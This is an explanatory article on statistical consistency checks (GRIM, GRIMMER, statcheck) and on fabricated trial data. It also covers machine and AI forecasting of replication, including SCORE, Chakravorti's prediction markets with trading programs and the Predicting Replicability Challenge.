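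GRIM works best on small samples. With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 two-decimal values between one whole number and the next are possible, so a wrong average picked at random would fail the test 72% of the time. With 80 people it would fail only 20% of the time, and with 100 or more it could never fail. Scales with several items also weaken the test. If each of the 28 people answers four questions and the paper averages all 112 answers, an average of 5.19, which is impossible with 28 answers, becomes possible (581/112). Reporting a third decimal place would raise the number of answers at which the test stops working from 100 to 1,000.

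GRIMMER extends the idea to standard deviations, which measure how spread out the answers are. Jordan Anaya devised it in 2016, and Allard later worked out a simpler, analytic version. If 28 ratings have an average of 5.18, they add up to 145. For a standard deviation s, the squares of the ratings must then add up to

27s² + 145²/28

The sum of the squared values has to be a whole number. It also has to be odd, because the values themselves add up to 145, which is odd, and squaring a whole number never changes whether it is odd or even. A reported standard deviation of 1.20 is impossible because it would require the squares to add up to 790, which is even. Standard deviations of 1.19 and 1.22 are both possible.

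DEBIT checks data with only two values, such as yes and no coded as 1 and 0. For such data, the average and the sample size determine the standard deviation. If 30% of 50 people say yes, the standard deviation must be 0.46, and any other figure is an error.

SPRITE reconstructs possible data. It starts with made-up answers that have the reported average, then repeatedly raises one answer and lowers another until the standard deviation also matches. Sometimes no set of answers works, or only strange ones do. If 20 people rate something from 1 to 7, with an average of 6.50 and a standard deviation of 1.57, then 18 of them must have answered 7, one must have answered 3 and one must have answered 1. Those answers are possible, but they might lead a reader to ask for the data.

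### How many papers fail?

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight psychology journals. It could read results in 16,695 of them. About half of those contained at least one inconsistency, and about one in eight contained a gross inconsistency. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental linguistics* (Etemady and Roettger, 2025) found almost identical rates in 13 linguistics journals. In *The GRIM Test* (2017), Brown and Heathers found an impossible mean in about half of the psychology articles they could test.

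| Check and field | Articles | Testable | At least one inconsistency | More serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| statcheck, psychology (1985–2013) | 30,717 | 16,695 | 49.6% | 12.9% (gross) |
| statcheck, linguistics (2000–2023) | 13,065 | 6,268 | 49% | 12% (gross) |
| GRIM, psychology | 260 | 71 | 51% | 23% (more than one) |

The rates per paper are high partly because papers report many tests. The median psychology article with results statcheck could read had 11 of them. Only 9.7% of individual p-values were inconsistent, and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent. Nuijten and colleagues found no sign that the problem was getting worse.

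Every one of these papers had passed peer review. LSE's *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (2018), a blog post by Nuijten, concludes that reviewers did not filter the errors out. As with failed replications, the figures show what reviewers missed but not how often they miss things. Presumably few reviewers recompute p-values.

Errors also tend to favour significant results. In psychology, 1.56% of the p-values that authors reported as significant were grossly inconsistent, compared with 0.97% of those they reported as non-significant. This may be because authors round p-values down on purpose or check welcome results less carefully, or because journals prefer papers whose errors produce significance. But the gap doesn't prove bias, since it also depends on how many results lie close to 0.05, where a small error can change whether a result is significant.

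### The dispute over statcheck's accuracy

In *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016), the psychologist Thomas Schmidt objected that statcheck flags correct results. When researchers run many tests, one is likely to be significant by chance, so they often raise their p-values to compensate. Statcheck cannot handle these corrected values. It flagged 18 results in one of Schmidt's own papers, of which only four were real errors, and 17 in another, of which only one was a real error. It would also pass a paper whose p-values should have been corrected but weren't, so he argues that a clean report proves nothing.

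The argument became heated because Chris Hartgerink, one of Nuijten's co-authors, had run statcheck on more than 50,000 papers and posted the reports on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. The German Psychological Society worried that wrongly flagged errors would damage reputations, and advised researchers not to use the program in articles or public postings. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues replied in their *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (2016) that they had tested the program against manual checks and published its shortcomings. They also defended public comment, because writing privately to authors about errors had never led to a documented correction. In a separate reply, Hartgerink (2016) agreed that statcheck makes mistakes and said he was rescanning the papers with a newer version.

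The manual checks covered 49 articles. statcheck read about two-thirds of the results that people had extracted by hand, missing most of the others because they were in tables or had an effect size between the test statistic and the p-value. It flagged 56 of the 775 results it read. Eleven of the flags were for correctly adjusted p-values, and another 11 were for "p = .000", which is strictly impossible but usually means that the p-value was very small. Agreement with the manual checks was better for gross inconsistencies (0.89, where 1 is perfect) than for inconsistencies in general (0.76).

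Nuijten and colleagues think corrections are too rare to distort their overall rates, because only 0.3% of their articles mentioned Bonferroni, the best-known correction. That search would have missed most other kinds. Statcheck's developers gave a stronger reply in 2017, showing that corrections explained only a small proportion of flags and that authors had often misreported the corrected results anyway.

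Etemady and Roettger cite the developers' estimate that statcheck is between 96.2% and 99.9% accurate. But only 4.3% of the results in the manual check were wrong, so a program that never flagged anything would have been about 96% accurate. Schmidt calculated from the developers' data that statcheck caught just 52% of the errors.

Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested the program on 187 short strings. It missed results with a semicolon instead of a comma, or with square brackets instead of round ones. It also mistook other statistics for χ² tests, including R², a measure of how well a model fits, and flagged them as wrong. Böschen concludes that nobody should use statcheck to detect errors. That goes too far, because he invented many of the strings to break the program, so they don't show how often it fails on real papers. He also wrote a rival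 tool for extracting results. *Evaluation of JATSdecoder as an automated text extraction tool for statistical results* (2021), which assesses that tool, reports that statcheck extracted 58% of the results in a hand-coded set.

Language models may be able to extract the numbers these checks need from papers. *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature* (Pleunes, 2025) found that AI extraction worked well for statcheck but poorly for GRIM, which needs the right sample size for each mean.

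PsychOpen, a publisher of psychology journals, has run statcheck on every accepted research article since 2017. In *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (2024), Nuijten and Wicherts compared two journals that adopted statcheck during peer review with two similar journals that did not, covering more than 7,000 articles. They found that both ordinary and gross inconsistencies fell considerably faster at the journals that used it. The journals were not assigned at random, so other changes in their policies may explain some of the difference.

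### What does a flag prove?

If the program has read the paper correctly, a flag proves that the reported numbers cannot all be right under the assumptions of the check. It doesn't show which number is wrong. The statcheck manual, *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, notes that the error could be in the test statistic or the degrees of freedom. For example, a paper might report "t(28) = 1.50, p < .05". If the t was a typo for 2.50, the true p-value is about 0.02 and the paper's conclusion stands. If the t was copied correctly, the result was not significant. Even then the effect may be real, because a small study can easily miss one.

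The impossible mean of 5.19 also has an innocent explanation. If one of the 28 people skipped the question, the average came from 27 answers, and 140/27 rounds to 5.19. The paper should have said so, but its finding would be unaffected. To find out how serious such errors were, Brown and Heathers asked for the data behind 21 of the articles that had failed the test. They received data for nine, all of which had at least one confirmed reporting error, and three of the nine needed extensive corrections. Authors with worse errors may have been less willing to share their data, so the proportion of failing articles that need extensive corrections could be higher than three in nine.

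Etemady and Roettger read the sentences around 164 gross inconsistencies. They could tell how the authors had interpreted the result in 155 cases, and in 132 of these (85%) the interpretation matched the reported p-value rather than the recomputed one. They regard these as errors that could affect a theory, but the interpretation would also match if the reported p-value was correct and the mistake was in the test statistic. The 85% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of interpretations that were wrong.

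A paper without flags may still be badly wrong. statcheck cannot detect a biased sample or a poor measure, and it skips any result it cannot read. Fabricated data can pass all of these checks, because someone who invents a spreadsheet of answers and analyses it with ordinary software will get means, standard deviations and p-values that agree with each other.

These checks therefore provide excellent ground truth for testing a judge on a narrow question. A tester can ask whether the judge notices that 5.19 is impossible, and the answer is not in dispute once someone has confirmed the sample size and ruled out missing data. But the tester cannot treat the flag as a label for the paper's main claim, because statcheck does not distinguish results that support that claim from minor preliminaries.

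### Do flagged papers replicate less often?

No published study seems to have compared the replication rates of flagged and unflagged papers, but there are reasons to expect a difference. Nuijten and colleagues cite earlier work in which reporting errors were more common in papers whose authors refused to share their data, which suggests that papers with errors tend to have other problems too. Results misreported as significant are also often borderline, and borderline results replicate less often even when they are reported correctly, so a fair comparison would have to allow for this.

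Even full reproductions were only modestly correlated with replication in SCORE. Recomputing a p-value is a much smaller test, so its result is probably weakly correlated with replication.

The existing replications could reveal only a large difference in replication rate between papers with and without gross inconsistencies. If 13 of the 100 papers in the 2015 psychology project contained one, roughly the usual share, the two groups' replication rates would have to differ by about 28 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Many of those inconsistencies would also be in results that nobody tried to replicate.

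### False data behind plausible summaries

All of these checks use the summary numbers in a paper. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, looked at what they miss. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020), he examined 526 trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, he obtained the individual records, a spreadsheet with a row for each patient, and checked them for impossible values, repeated sequences and copied rows.

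He found false data, meaning anything from incorrect calculations to fabricated patients, in 67 of the 153 trials with individual records (44%) and in six of the other 373 (2%). He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its false data were bad enough that a journal would have retracted it. There were 40 zombies among the trials with records (26%) and three among the rest (1%).

The comparison exaggerates how much the records helped, because Carlisle did not request them at random. At first he asked for them only when a trial already looked suspicious. From early 2019, the journal routinely requested them for trials from the countries that submitted the most. Prior suspicion therefore cannot explain why he found false data in 59 of the 137 trials with records (43%) after that change. Across all submissions, the share in which he found false data rose from 4% before the change to 29% after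 it. False data is unlikely to have become seven times as common in a few months, so he had probably been missing most of it before the change.

Checks on summary statistics would have missed most of the false data. Carlisle also tested whether the groups in each trial were more alike or more different at the start than random allocation would usually make them. Of the 73 trials with false data, 61 showed nothing unusual at his threshold (p < 0.01). The problem was not always obvious even in the records. The journal had already published one trial, after five revisions, when Carlisle sorted its 536 rows by age, height and weight and saw that whole blocks of data were copies. In another case, the authors explained that a medical student had made up the data.

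Some false data was visible in the manuscripts. One trial reported 32 rates, such as 26 patients out of 100, and the first number was even every time. In another, 21 of the 23 reported p-values were wrong.

Carlisle acknowledges that the "zombie" label is his opinion and that he may have looked harder at trials from countries he distrusted. His article also gives the number of trials with false data as 73 in most places but 74 in one, and the number of zombies as 43 and then 44. These small discrepancies would fail a consistency check but don't change his findings.

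Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, followed up 209 of the later submissions. Thirty-five had problems serious enough to warrant retraction, and the journal had the individual records for all 35. These trials came from single hospitals or centres and tended to have fewer authors, but otherwise Bramley and colleagues could not reliably tell them from the rest. A standard checklist for judging bias in trials did not help either, rating 34% of the 35 worst trials as high-risk, compared with 44% of trials with milder problems.

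A reviewer who sees only the manuscript, and not the individual records, will therefore miss many fabricated trials, and so will an AI system, however good its judgement. Only six of the 209 manuscripts said that these records were openly available, and another 28 offered them on request.

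## What did models trained on past replications learn?

Before large language models, several research groups tried to predict replication with ordinary machine learning. They trained a program on papers with known replication results to find features associated with success or failure, then tested it on papers it had not seen. The best-known models were right about 70% of the time, not far below the early prediction markets. But a model can do fairly well by classifying studies according to which kinds tended to fail in its training set, without assessing the individual study.

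### Statistics and design

*Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues, 2019) used 131 replications, 56 of them successful, from the 2015 psychology project, the experimental economics project and two of the Many Labs projects. For each original study, the team recorded the sample size, effect size and p-value, and whether the finding was an interaction, in which one factor changes the effect of another. They also recorded less obvious features, such as the paper's length, its citations and how participants were paid.

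Their best model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. One tree might test whether the sample was larger than some cutoff, then whether the finding was an interaction, and then predict whether the study would replicate. Each tree uses a random selection of the features.

The team tested the model with cross-validation, repeatedly training it on four-fifths of the studies and having it predict the remaining fifth. The model was about 70% accurate, while always predicting failure would have been 57% accurate. Its AUC was 0.77 in the paper's abstract and 0.79 in the main text. It correctly predicted 80% of the failures but only 56% of the successes.

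These figures could be inflated, because the team also used the held-out studies to choose between algorithms. They therefore registered predictions for the 21 *Nature* and *Science* experiments before anyone had run the replications. The model predicted 15 of the 21 outcomes correctly (71%), with an AUC of 0.73. The prediction market got 18 right, and predicting success every time would have gotten 13 right. Where the model and the market disagreed, the model had often wrongly predicted failure. That may be because only 43% of its training studies had replicated, compared with 62% of the new ones.

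The original study's statistical power, p-value and effect size contributed most to the predictions. A model that used only the effect size and p-value did somewhat worse than the full model. Whether a finding was an interaction also mattered. Only eight of 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of the 90 other findings. Altmejd and colleagues suggest that interactions are harder to detect reliably because measurement error in either factor can obscure them. Researchers who find no effect in their whole sample may also look for one in a subgroup.

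An AUC of this size is of limited use to a journal editor. If the editor set the model's threshold to wrongly flag fewer than a tenth of the claims that would replicate, they would catch only about 30% of those that would not.

### The words of the paper

Yang Yang, Wu Youyou and Brian Uzzi used only the words in papers and left out the numbers. Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Weed Out Faulty Scientific Research* (2020), an article from Uzzi's business school, describes their method. They counted how often each word appeared next to every other word in two million scientific abstracts, which gave them a numerical map of how scientists use words. They then trained a model on the full text of 96 psychology papers, 60% of which had failed to replicate.

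In *The Replicability of Scientific Findings Using Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yang (2019) tested a model on 317 studies from a range of disciplines. The model was right between 65% and 78% of the time. Uzzi's explanation is that authors who have doubts about a study phrase things differently without noticing, but this is a guess because the team could not tell which patterns the model was using.

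In *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023) trained a text model on 388 studies that researchers had tried to replicate. They then applied it to 14,126 papers, nearly everything that six leading psychology journals had published in 20 years. The average replicability score was 0.42, according to Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Researchers Navigate the “Replication Crisis”* (2023). Experiments averaged about 0.39 and other kinds of study about 0.50. Papers that got more media coverage had lower scores, while the prestige of the author's university made no difference.

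These are all forecasts, and researchers have replicated only a small fraction of the 14,126 papers. The average is close to the success rate in similar collections of past replications (43% in Altmejd and colleagues' data), so a model that had learned only its training set's base rate could have produced it. The gap between experiments and other studies may be real, or the model may have applied a chance pattern in a few hundred training papers to thousands of others.

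Uzzi also told Kellogg Insight that the numbers in papers were "basically uncorrelated with replication". That seems inconsistent with the random forest, which relied on those numbers more than anything else, and with the early markets, where studies with very small p-values replicated far more often than the rest.

Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024), in *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, asked whether the words add anything once a model already has the other facts. They collected 299 replicated studies, 42% of them successful, and gave a regression model up to three sets of inputs:

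- **Background facts:** these included the study's statistics and design, its authors, 45 topic keywords and which project had replicated it.
- **Word vectors:** each word gets 100 numbers that reflect the company it keeps in academic articles, and the model receives the average over all the words in the study's description.
- **Style measures:** these included readability, the shape of the narrative, and how often the authors used words from categories such as certainty or positive emotion.

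The researchers split the studies at random into training and test sets 10,000 times and averaged the results. They also trained the model once on papers published before 2012 and tested it on 63 later studies.

| Inputs | AUC, random splits | AUC, later papers |
|---|---|---|
| Background facts | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Word vectors | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Style measures | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| All three | 0.72 | 0.82 |

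The words predicted replication about as well as the background facts did, but combining the two raised the AUC by only about 0.03 over the facts alone in the random splits. The improvement was much larger on later papers, though that result comes from a single small test set. Adding text from abstracts did not improve the predictions.

Papers whose findings replicated contained more quantifiers ("more", "each"), more prepositions and more words expressing certainty. Papers whose findings failed to replicate had vaguer and more positive descriptions, and more of them were written as a story in which tension builds and then resolves. Herzenstein and colleagues think that authors have hunches about whether their findings are true, and that these hunches affect their writing.

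The evidence for particular words is weak. Of the 16 features the analysis linked to success, only three were individually significant at the 5% level. Some features also seem to reflect a paper's subject more than its style. Leisure words such as "games" and "music" were associated with success, and anxiety words such as "fear" and "avoidance" with failure, so the keywords may not have fully controlled for topic.

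### Assessing a study or recognising its type

In a 2023 letter, *The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability*, the psychologist Molly Crockett and four colleagues objected to the 14,126-paper analysis. Two of them explained the argument in AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*. The model was trained on only 388 papers, mostly prominent ones that someone had thought worth replicating, and its developers then applied it to journals and subfields that differed a lot from those. Uzzi had recommended it for studies especially hard to repeat, such as ten-year projects, but these probably resemble the training papers least. Authors could also raise their scores by rewording a paper without changing the study.

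Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023) reran the analysis in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* and found 37 duplicate entries among the 388 papers, as well as three papers labelled as both successes and failures. Duplicates can inflate a test score because the same paper may appear in both the training and test data. But when they removed the faulty entries and tuned the model themselves, its AUC was 0.76, slightly above the 0.74 originally reported, so duplicates do not explain its performance.

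More damagingly, Mottelson and Kontogiorgos also found that the model's scores were related to features of the writing that have no obvious bearing on whether a result is true, such as the number of nouns. Of 220 linguistic features, 75 correlated significantly with the scores, and five still did after a correction for the number of tests. They suspect that the model learned from language style, which may differ between subfields and journals.

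Wu, Yang and Uzzi answered both letters in *Reply to Crockett et al. and Mottelson and Kontogiorgos* (2023). AI Snake Oil complains that the reply did not address the substance of the criticism, but its writers are hardly neutral. The modellers' own checks provide three arguments in their defence.

They had added the authors' gender and institutions to the 2020 model's training data, and its predictions barely changed. They also found no sign that a paper's discipline affected the predictions. This is only weakly reassuring, because the words of a paper may already reveal its field without a label. Altmejd and colleagues found that removing the discipline labels barely reduced their model's performance, but other features carried much of the same information. For example, 44% of their social psychology studies tested interactions, compared with 27% in cognitive psychology.

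A better defence is that Wu and colleagues trained a model on one subfield and tested it on another, as AI Snake Oil acknowledges. A model that only recognised subfields should fail this test. However, all the papers still came from replication projects, and mostly from prestigious journals, so the test provides little evidence of how well the model would work on papers outside that group.

The model's scores also correlated with the original p-values (−0.42) and sample sizes (0.31), even though the team had removed those numbers from the text. The model may have picked up something about the strength of the evidence, but a model that recognised only the kind of study would show similar correlations, because typical sample sizes differ between kinds of study.

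One way to settle the matter is to compare only claims of the same type. Altmejd and colleagues' figures show why this matters. Imagine a judge that knows whether each finding is an interaction and nothing else. It predicts failure for all 41 interactions and success for the other 90 findings. It would be right about 33 + 48 = 81 of the 131 studies, or 62%. There are 56 × 75 = 4,200 ways to pair a success with a failure. The judge ranks 48 × 33 = 1,584 of these pairs correctly and ties on another 2,280, so

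AUC = (1,584 + ½ × 2,280) / 4,200 ≈ 0.65

That is more than half of the distance from chance to the random forest's AUC of 0.77, using only one fact about the design. The fact is relevant, since interactions may be less reliable. But this judge's AUC is exactly 0.5 among interactions alone or among the other findings alone, so an editor could not use it to decide which of two interaction studies to trust.

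Herzenstein and colleagues made a very strict comparison of this kind. Six of their articles contained both a study that replicated and one that did not, so the authors, journal and general topic were the same. Of 62 language features, 26 differed by at least 0.3 standard deviations between the two, and 20 of those differed in the direction the main analysis predicted. With only six pairs, though, roughly half of the features would differ by that much by chance alone. The studies that replicated also had smaller p-values and larger effects, so their authors may have written more confidently because they could see stronger results.

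Another approach is to edit the papers. Rewriting only a paper's prose should barely change a sound judge's forecast, but cutting only the reported sample from 400 people to 40 should lower it. A model that never receives the sample size cannot pass the second part of this test.

### SCORE's three systems

SCORE tried machine prediction on a much wider range of papers. Its three systems were Synthetic Markets (Pennsylvania State University), MACROSCORE (University of Southern California), and A+ (TwoSix Technologies). The teams' methods included artificial markets, models built on interpretable features, reasoning over networks of linked facts, and software that maps the structure of a paper's argument.

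Rajtmajer, Griffin and colleagues (2022), in *A Synthetic Prediction Market for Estimating Confidence in Published Work*, describe an early version of the Penn State system. It works like a human prediction market, except that the traders are simple programs:

1. Software extracts 41 features from a paper, including p-values, sample size, citations, the authors' records and the standing of the journal.
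2. Each trading program starts with some cash and a rule, based on those features, for when to bet that a claim will or will not replicate.
3. During training, the market pays out according to known replication results. Programs that lose money disappear, while profitable ones survive and produce slightly altered copies.
4. After many rounds, the surviving programs trade on a new paper, and the closing price is the forecast.

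In cross-validation on 192 papers from earlier replication projects, the market produced forecasts for only 68, of which 89% were correct. The other papers got no forecast because a program does not trade unless its training data included a sufficiently similar paper. Using the market's forecasts where they existed and tossing a coin for the other 124 papers would have given an overall accuracy of about 64%.

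A later version did badly on new papers. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2023), in *A prototype hybrid prediction market for estimating replicability of published work*, trained the programs on 400 replication outcomes and on expert evaluations, then tested them on 12 further claims. The programs traded on seven and were right about two. Seven claims are too few to show that the system was worse than chance, but it clearly did not match the earlier 89%.

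*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, the final evaluation, found that none of the three systems could pick out the claims that replicated. SCORE's leaders were slightly more positive in public. Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, told The New York Times (2026) that the AI was "picking up some kind of signal" but would need to be much more accurate. The Center for Open Science says the results call for some caution about the earlier successes.

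The failure is consistent with the shortcut criticism, since cues that work within a few psychology projects may be useless across SCORE's 62 journals. *A metric of knowledge as information compression reflects reproducibility predictions* similarly argues that known predictors of replication explain only a modest part of the variation and may not apply in other fields. But the failure does not prove the criticism, because the SCORE systems also had a different target, expert ratings rather than replication results.

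The systems matched the spread of those ratings modestly well, but that is a weak test. Shuffling the experts' ratings among 100 claims would leave the spread unchanged but give an AUC of about 0.5.

The experts' ratings did contain useful information, because SCORE's human forecasts had a median AUC of 0.76. Much of that information must have been lost in the copying. Suppose that experts' forecasts have a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes, as in the early markets, and that a system's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with the experts' forecasts. If the system has no other information about the outcomes, its own correlation with them is only

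0.4 × 0.58 ≈ 0.23

With 37 outcomes, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.16, so a tester could easily mistake this system for one with no skill.

A system trained on expert opinion also learns the experts' mistakes. It might still beat the typical expert by learning what experts have in common and ignoring their individual quirks. But it has no way to learn that the experts as a group are too optimistic, as the traders in the early markets were.

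The SCORE teams had a practical reason to use opinions, since they had far more human forecasts than replication results. Opinions may still be useful training data when outcomes are this scarce, as long as the final score depends only on outcomes. Researchers could test how much the choice of training target matters by training the same system twice, once on expert ratings and once on replication results, and scoring both versions on claims that neither has seen. The Penn State pilot used both kinds of data and still did badly, which suggests that adding a few hundred outcomes is not enough by itself.

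## How well do AI systems predict replications in blind competitions?

SCORE tested only three machine systems, and none could tell which claims would replicate. In 2025, the Center for Open Science opened the problem to anyone through its Predicting Replicability Challenge. The competition was blind, meaning that teams submitted their forecasts before the replication results were public. Their systems therefore should not have been able to look up the answers or learn them in training.

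### How the competition worked

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a US health charity, funded the competition. Under the Center for Open Science's rules, teams began with 300 replication outcomes chosen from the FORRT database, and the organisers promised more during the year. They then received a set of new claims and had several weeks to give each a probability of replicating. Teams could use any automated method, from a large language model to an ordinary regression.

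For each claim, the organisers gave teams details of the article, the result that someone had tried to replicate and, where possible, the effect size and p-value. Teams could also read the full papers. In one example from the Center for Open Science, a paper found that people who perceived more conflict between their goals felt more pressed for time. The paper reported only "p < .05", but the organisers gave the teams an exact value of 0.006. For another claim, about unemployment and attitudes to the European Union, the organisers had no effect size and knew only that the p-value was below 0.001.

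Each team could submit up to three sets of forecasts per round. Only its best set counted towards the prizes of up to $15,000, and the organisers' charts show only that set.

### Three rounds

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts due | October 2025 | January 2026 | June 2026 |
| Source of the outcomes | SCORE | SCORE | Replicability Project: Health Behavior |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
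| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Base rate | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Median AUC | 0.53 | 0.66 | – |
| Median accuracy | 51% | 63% | – |
| Gap in replication rate between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths of claims | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

In Round 1, every team would have done better by answering 0.5 for every claim. The teams beat random numbers between 0 and 1, but that is a very low standard, because these score about 0.33 on average.

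The Brier score's components show that the teams did poorly because their forecasts had almost no resolution. A claim had roughly a 50% chance of replicating whether a team gave it a low probability or a high one. When forecasts contain no information, moving them further from 0.5 makes the expected score worse. For example, a team that randomly gave half of the claims a probability of 0.7 and the other half 0.3 would expect to score about 0.29, while an equally uninformed team that stayed close to 0.5 would score about 0.25.

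Before Round 2, the organisers released the Round 1 outcomes for the teams to train on. In Round 2, every team's best set scored below 0.25, as did nearly all of the models. About 78% of the top-rated fifth of claims replicated, compared with 33% of the bottom-rated fifth. Calibration also improved, but the forecasts were still too extreme. According to the Center for Open Science, claims with forecasts below 0.3 replicated more often than the teams expected, and claims with forecasts above 0.9 replicated less often. Forecasts for the two outcomes also overlapped a lot, centring on about 0.6 for claims that replicated and about 0.5 for claims that didn't.

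The new training data probably helped, because the outcomes came from the same programme as the Round 2 claims. The evidence is only circumstantial, because seven of the 15 teams were new and the eight returning teams had had time to improve their methods.

Round 1 outcomes may also have given teams an advantage in Round 2. SCORE's main replication paper covers 274 claims from 164 papers, so the 262 claims in the first two rounds very likely included several from the same paper. Claims from one paper may tend to succeed or fail together, so if a paper contributed claims to both rounds, its Round 1 outcomes could have helped teams predict its Round 2 outcomes. In their announcements, the organisers don't say whether they kept each paper's claims in the same round.

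Round 3 could not have this problem, since its claims came from a different project. That made it a better test of whether the systems had learned something general, but it was much smaller. The organisers gave the teams 46 claims, and replicators finished replicating 41 of them in time.

The systems still separated the claims somewhat. In the top-rated fifth, 61% replicated, compared with 29% in the bottom-rated fifth. But a fifth of 41 claims is only about eight. If every team had put the same eight claims at the top and the same eight at the bottom, the standard error of the gap would be about 23 points, so the 32-point gap is encouraging but not strong evidence by itself. In Round 2, each fifth contained 26 claims, and the 45-point gap was more than three times its standard error.

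Calibration got worse in Round 3. The claims that teams rated most likely to replicate did so much less often than predicted. The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams had anchored on the replication rates in the first two rounds, which were higher than the 46% in Round 3.

This can explain only a small part of the decline. Misjudging the overall rate by ten points adds about 0.01 to a Brier score. That could move a team from 0.245 to 0.255, but several teams scored much higher. Those teams must have been confidently wrong about particular claims.

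Bad luck may account for some of the other misses. A perfectly calibrated team that gave half of the claims a probability of 0.6 and the other half 0.4 would have an expected score of 0.24. It would still score worse than 0.25 about one time in four with 41 claims, and about one time in eight with 130.

### What a score of 0.25 or 0.20 means

Luck can also help a team with no skill, especially if it has three attempts. Suppose a team assigns 0.6 and 0.4 by tossing a coin. On 41 claims, one set of these forecasts has about a 27% chance of scoring below 0.25. If the team submits three independent sets, the chance that at least one of them does so is

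1 − (1 − 0.27)³ ≈ 0.61

Eight of 15 teams scored below 0.25 in Round 3, which is hardly any evidence of skill. Real teams' three sets were probably similar to each other, which would reduce the advantage of having three, but a team could still easily score below 0.25 by chance.

The Round 2 result is much harder to attribute to luck. On 130 claims, the coin-tossing team would have about a one-in-three chance of getting at least one set below 0.25, and 15 teams would be very unlikely to all do so by chance.

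Even if it isn't due to luck, a score just below 0.25 means very little. A team can score 0.24 by sorting the claims into two groups that replicate 60% and 40% of the time, which would not help a journal or funder much.

The organisers want models that consistently achieve Brier scores below 0.20. A perfectly calibrated judge that sorted claims into two equal groups would score 0.20 if about 72% of one group replicated and about 28% of the other. Its accuracy and AUC would both be about 0.72. Pooled human forecasts have scored close to 0.20, with about 0.19 in the early prediction markets and 0.22 in the market on classic studies. The 0.20 threshold is therefore a reasonable goal for a system meant to replace a panel of experts, but not for one meant to outperform it.

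### What did the winning teams do?

The winners' methods do not seem to be public yet, so it is unclear whether the best systems were large language models that read the papers or simple models that relied on the p-value and sample size. After the competition ends, teams must publish their forecasts and describe their methods, but they can keep their models private.

This makes the results hard to interpret, because nobody outside the competition can say how much of the teams' performance with automated methods came from modern AI. A team could have done poorly by using a strong language model badly, or done well with a method that existed ten years ago.

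The organisers could also average the teams' forecasts. Markets and surveys already pool human forecasts, so comparing a typical team with a pool of experts puts the AI systems at a disadvantage.

### Markets that mix people and programs

The Penn State team behind one of SCORE's machine systems tried combining machine forecasts with human ones. In April 2023, it ran prediction markets on 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields, whose outcomes were still unpublished (Chakravorti). Some markets contained only trading programs, which the team had trained on 402 earlier replications. Others also included researchers, who had received the papers two days earlier and had $25 to invest in each claim. The team also ran markets with only researchers for economics, sociology and psychology.

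The programs were not language models. They bet according to features of each paper, much as in the team's earlier markets.

Chakravorti concludes that the mixed markets consistently matched or outperformed both alternatives. Volunteers working with AI models argue on PREreview, a preprint review site, that the results contradict this. In psychology, the researchers' average absolute error was 0.378, compared with 0.523 for the mixed markets. In marketing and education, the programs did better on their own than with people.

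The critique also points out that the programs predicted success for all 30 claims, with closing prices ranging only from about 0.61 to 0.76. Seventeen of the claims replicated, so the programs were 57% accurate, which anyone could match by always predicting success. The mixed markets predicted 16 correctly.

The programs' prices may have contained a little more information than their verdicts. Across the 30 claims, the prices had an AUC of about 0.62 for the programs and 0.65 for the mixed markets. With so few claims, both figures could easily be due to luck.

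The 15 claims with all three kinds of market allow a direct comparison between machines and pooled researchers. The published prices give these scores:

| Market | Correct out of 15 | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers only | 9 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Researchers and programs | 7 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| Programs only | 8 | 0.26 | 0.60 |

The researchers did best on accuracy and Brier score, while the mixed markets were best at ranking, but fifteen claims are too few to show which is better. One of the published numbers also appears to be wrong. For one sociology claim, the paper lists the researchers' closing price as 0.23 but their prediction as "replicated", an inconsistency noted in the critique. If the price was 0.77, the researchers were right about ten claims, with a Brier score of 0.21 and an AUC of 0.77, and they lead on all three measures. The mixed markets' apparent advantage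 in sociology would also nearly disappear, because the researchers' average error there would fall from 0.536 to 0.428, compared with 0.424 for the mixed markets.

The programs' error was largest in psychology, even though psychology supplied 252 of their 402 training examples.

### Asking a language model to take part in the study

A researcher can also predict a replication by having a language model answer the study's questions many times, as if it were a participant, and then analysing the answers. The researcher doesn't ask the model whether the study will replicate.

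*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) used language models' answers to study questions to predict whether 14 text-based studies from Many Labs 2 would replicate. Nine of them had replicated with people. In one study, participants imagine buying something and say whether they would travel 20 minutes to another shop to save $20. People are more willing to travel if the item costs $30 than if it costs $250. The team collected 1,000 answers from a model for each setup and ran the original statistical test on them. They counted a significant effect in the original direction as a prediction that the study would replicate.

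GPT-4o and three small open models were each tested at several temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Among results with usable answers for at least ten studies, the best F1 score was 0.77, from the small model Mistral 7B. It was right on eight of the 11 studies for which it gave usable answers.

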